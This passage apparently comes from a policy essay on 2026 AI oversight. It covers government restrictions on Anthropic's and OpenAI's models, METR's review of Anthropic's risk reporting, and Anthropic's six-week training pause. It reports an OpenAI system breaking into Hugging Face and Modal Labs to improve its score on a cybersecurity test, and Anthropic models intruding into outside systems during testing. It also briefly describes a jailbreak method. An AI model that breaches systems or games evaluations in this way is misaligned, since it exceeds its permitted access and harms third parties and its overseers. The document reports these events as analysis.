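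Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. American and British government experts had helped test the safeguards before the launch, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws. It also warned that almost all new releases would stop if the government applied the same standard to every company and recalled models over one narrow jailbreak.

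Both arguments are sound if Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately. The first is about marginal risk, and the second is the usual objection to worst-case reasoning, since no company can promise that its safeguards will never fail. But Anthropic was quickly losing customers and had a strong incentive to present the problem as minor. The government published neither its order nor its evidence, so outsiders had only Anthropic's account.

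The procedure was very different from ordinary export licensing, which gives the Departments of Defense, State and Energy 30 days to make recommendations. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that Commerce most likely used its power to tell a company privately that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often used this power against particular Chinese chip buyers, but had never before applied it to every foreigner in the world.

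Commerce let some organizations use Mythos again in late June and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had added safeguards against a weakness that Amazon researchers had identified. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Anthropic had also agreed to look for and report security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and work with officials on how to release current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls. The result resembled a CFIUS mitigation agreement, except that the product was already on the market. The new safeguards suggest that the order was more than the "misunderstanding" Anthropic had called it, though a company in that position might have accepted safeguards it thought unnecessary.

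While Anthropic's models were offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* attributes the request to two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. Altman also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26, OpenAI opened a preview to organizations that the government had approved, about 20 of them according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", the Miami Herald reported.

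OpenAI said publicly that this shouldn't become the normal way to release models, because it kept them from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. It went along because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests, with OpenAI's engineers in Washington to answer questions, and the company released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9.

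| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Commerce order after release | White House request before release |
| Legal basis | Probably export-control law | None stated; officially voluntary |
| Restriction | No foreign users, so Anthropic withdrew both models | About 20 approved organizations |
| Time without general access | 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days after the preview began |
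| What preceded wider access | New safeguards and promises to cooperate | More tests and meetings |

A White House official denied that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just watched Commerce shut down a competitor's best products, so it had good reason to treat the request as an order. A company in that position can't appeal because the government hasn't officially made a decision.

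Critics opposed both restrictions mainly on competitive grounds. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limiting access to the best American models would undermine the strategy of winning a global AI race (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). The government's supporters could reply that checking a tool that may help hackers attack hospitals is worth a delay of only two or three weeks. Neither side could cite published test results showing whether the delay had reduced the danger.

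It's also unclear what triggers an intervention. OpenAI's updated cyber model rivaled Mythos but drew little official reaction. One legitimate difference is that OpenAI offered it to security professionals, while Fable was on general sale. Just Security notes a theory less flattering to officials, that they singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February.

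The administration could have settled such doubts by publishing its rules, but in August it said it had no plans to release its framework for vetting models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Gizmodo. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because it prevents developers from training for the test and attackers from learning which weaknesses worry the government, but neither benefit comes from hiding who decides and by what standard.

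By September, the US government was again relying on voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a set of these commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*. Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

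### How well Anthropic assessed itself

Companies can police themselves only if their risk reports are accurate. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published an outside check of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR had read a private version of the report and other internal data, and it concentrated on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

A model crosses the threshold for that danger if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research plausibly explains the increase (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but short of a doubling.

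The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

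An estimate of 1.97 is too close to two to support a confident claim that the true acceleration is below two. If such estimates are typically off by about 0.2 in either direction, there is a 44% chance that the true acceleration is above two. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would lower that chance, but not enough to make it negligible.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold the company had set for itself. As far as METR could tell, the report understated how close Anthropic was to that threshold.

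Anthropic treated Opus 4 as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. In August 2026, it couldn't rule out a doubling either, but it told the public that none had happened. Crossing the threshold can also make an outside review mandatory, so an estimate slightly below two could have let the company avoid one. Anthropic still let METR see the private version, which is the only reason outsiders know it differed from the public one.

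METR had raised a related concern about the February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, objecting that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. METR was also skeptical of relying on surveys, which seldom produce well-calibrated answers. The August report at least quantified the acceleration, so the criticism may have had some effect.

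Outside review has limits too. METR published a second study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff who worked on it thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, since methods for speeding up research would be dangerous if careless developers had them. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

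The August wording was soon out of date. In early November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

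### Six weeks in November

Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation. Anthropic had decided, without an incident prompting it, that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than the company had at the time, and it wanted at least six weeks to improve both.

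Anthropic also halted the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees the delay as a small first step toward a limit on how fast AI can help build its successors.

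Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

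Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay could set Anthropic back a good deal against its rivals. But the company's researchers kept working and can use what they learn once training starts, so most of the lost time may be recovered. The project's model suggests that the 14-day wait would slow progress more. Keeping that wait in place throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

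These forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself, and they cover only part of the delay's purpose. Suppose better security lowers the chance that someone steals the new model from 5% to 3%, and a theft would cause a loss of 5,000. The six-week delay would then prevent an expected loss of 100, even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. How well Anthropic used the time matters more than the length of the delay, and it hasn't yet published the results.

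After the announcement, one commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a point in its normal cycle when it would have moved its computers to other work anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be hard to fake. Outside evaluators may be able to tell who is right, because Anthropic has given them access similar to an employee's. The company had also gone public less than two weeks earlier, so misleading investors about the schedule of its main product would be a serious legal risk.

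Anthropic's policy did not obviously require the delay. In April 2026, Anthropic had clarified in an amendment that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. It used that freedom in November, as it had effectively done with Mythos Preview. When extra caution is left to executives' discretion, they can also drop it without amending the policy or explaining their decision.

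Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about earlier, temporary slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

OpenAI's pause that summer was more obviously a reaction to events. One of its AI systems had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Modal Labs, a computing company, while trying to improve its score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Persuading colleagues to stop is much easier after a break-in than before one, so Anthropic's delay is more informative about how a company weighs risk. However, Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests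 that summer, so its executives had evidence that the danger was real.

### Refusals and harms that nobody sees

Companies choose which of their decisions to announce, so the public record overrepresents restraint that makes them look responsible. Anthropic itself publicized Mythos Preview and the November delay, while a former employee and journalists revealed the unapproved test in India. CFIUS counts the deals that parties abandon, but AI companies publish no comparable count of the models, features or customers they turned down, so nobody can calculate how often their safety staff win an argument.

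A record of releases without disaster is weak evidence that a company's releases are safe. If a company releases ten models, each with a 2% chance of enabling a catastrophe, the chance that no catastrophe happens is 82%. If the risk is 0.2% per model, that chance is 98%. Ten releases without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. Small incidents are more useful evidence because they happen more often, but companies decide how hard to look for them, and Anthropic missed a gap in its own filters for eleven months.

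Harm that a delay prevented is even harder to identify. If nobody steals Anthropic's next model, the better security may have stopped a thief, or no thief may have tried. The 19 days without Fable might have protected a power company from an attack, or might only have kept its engineers from finding flaws in their own systems. GPT-2 is a rare case that allows a rough comparison. Two students published a similar model while OpenAI was still withholding its own, and nobody reported serious harm from the students' model.
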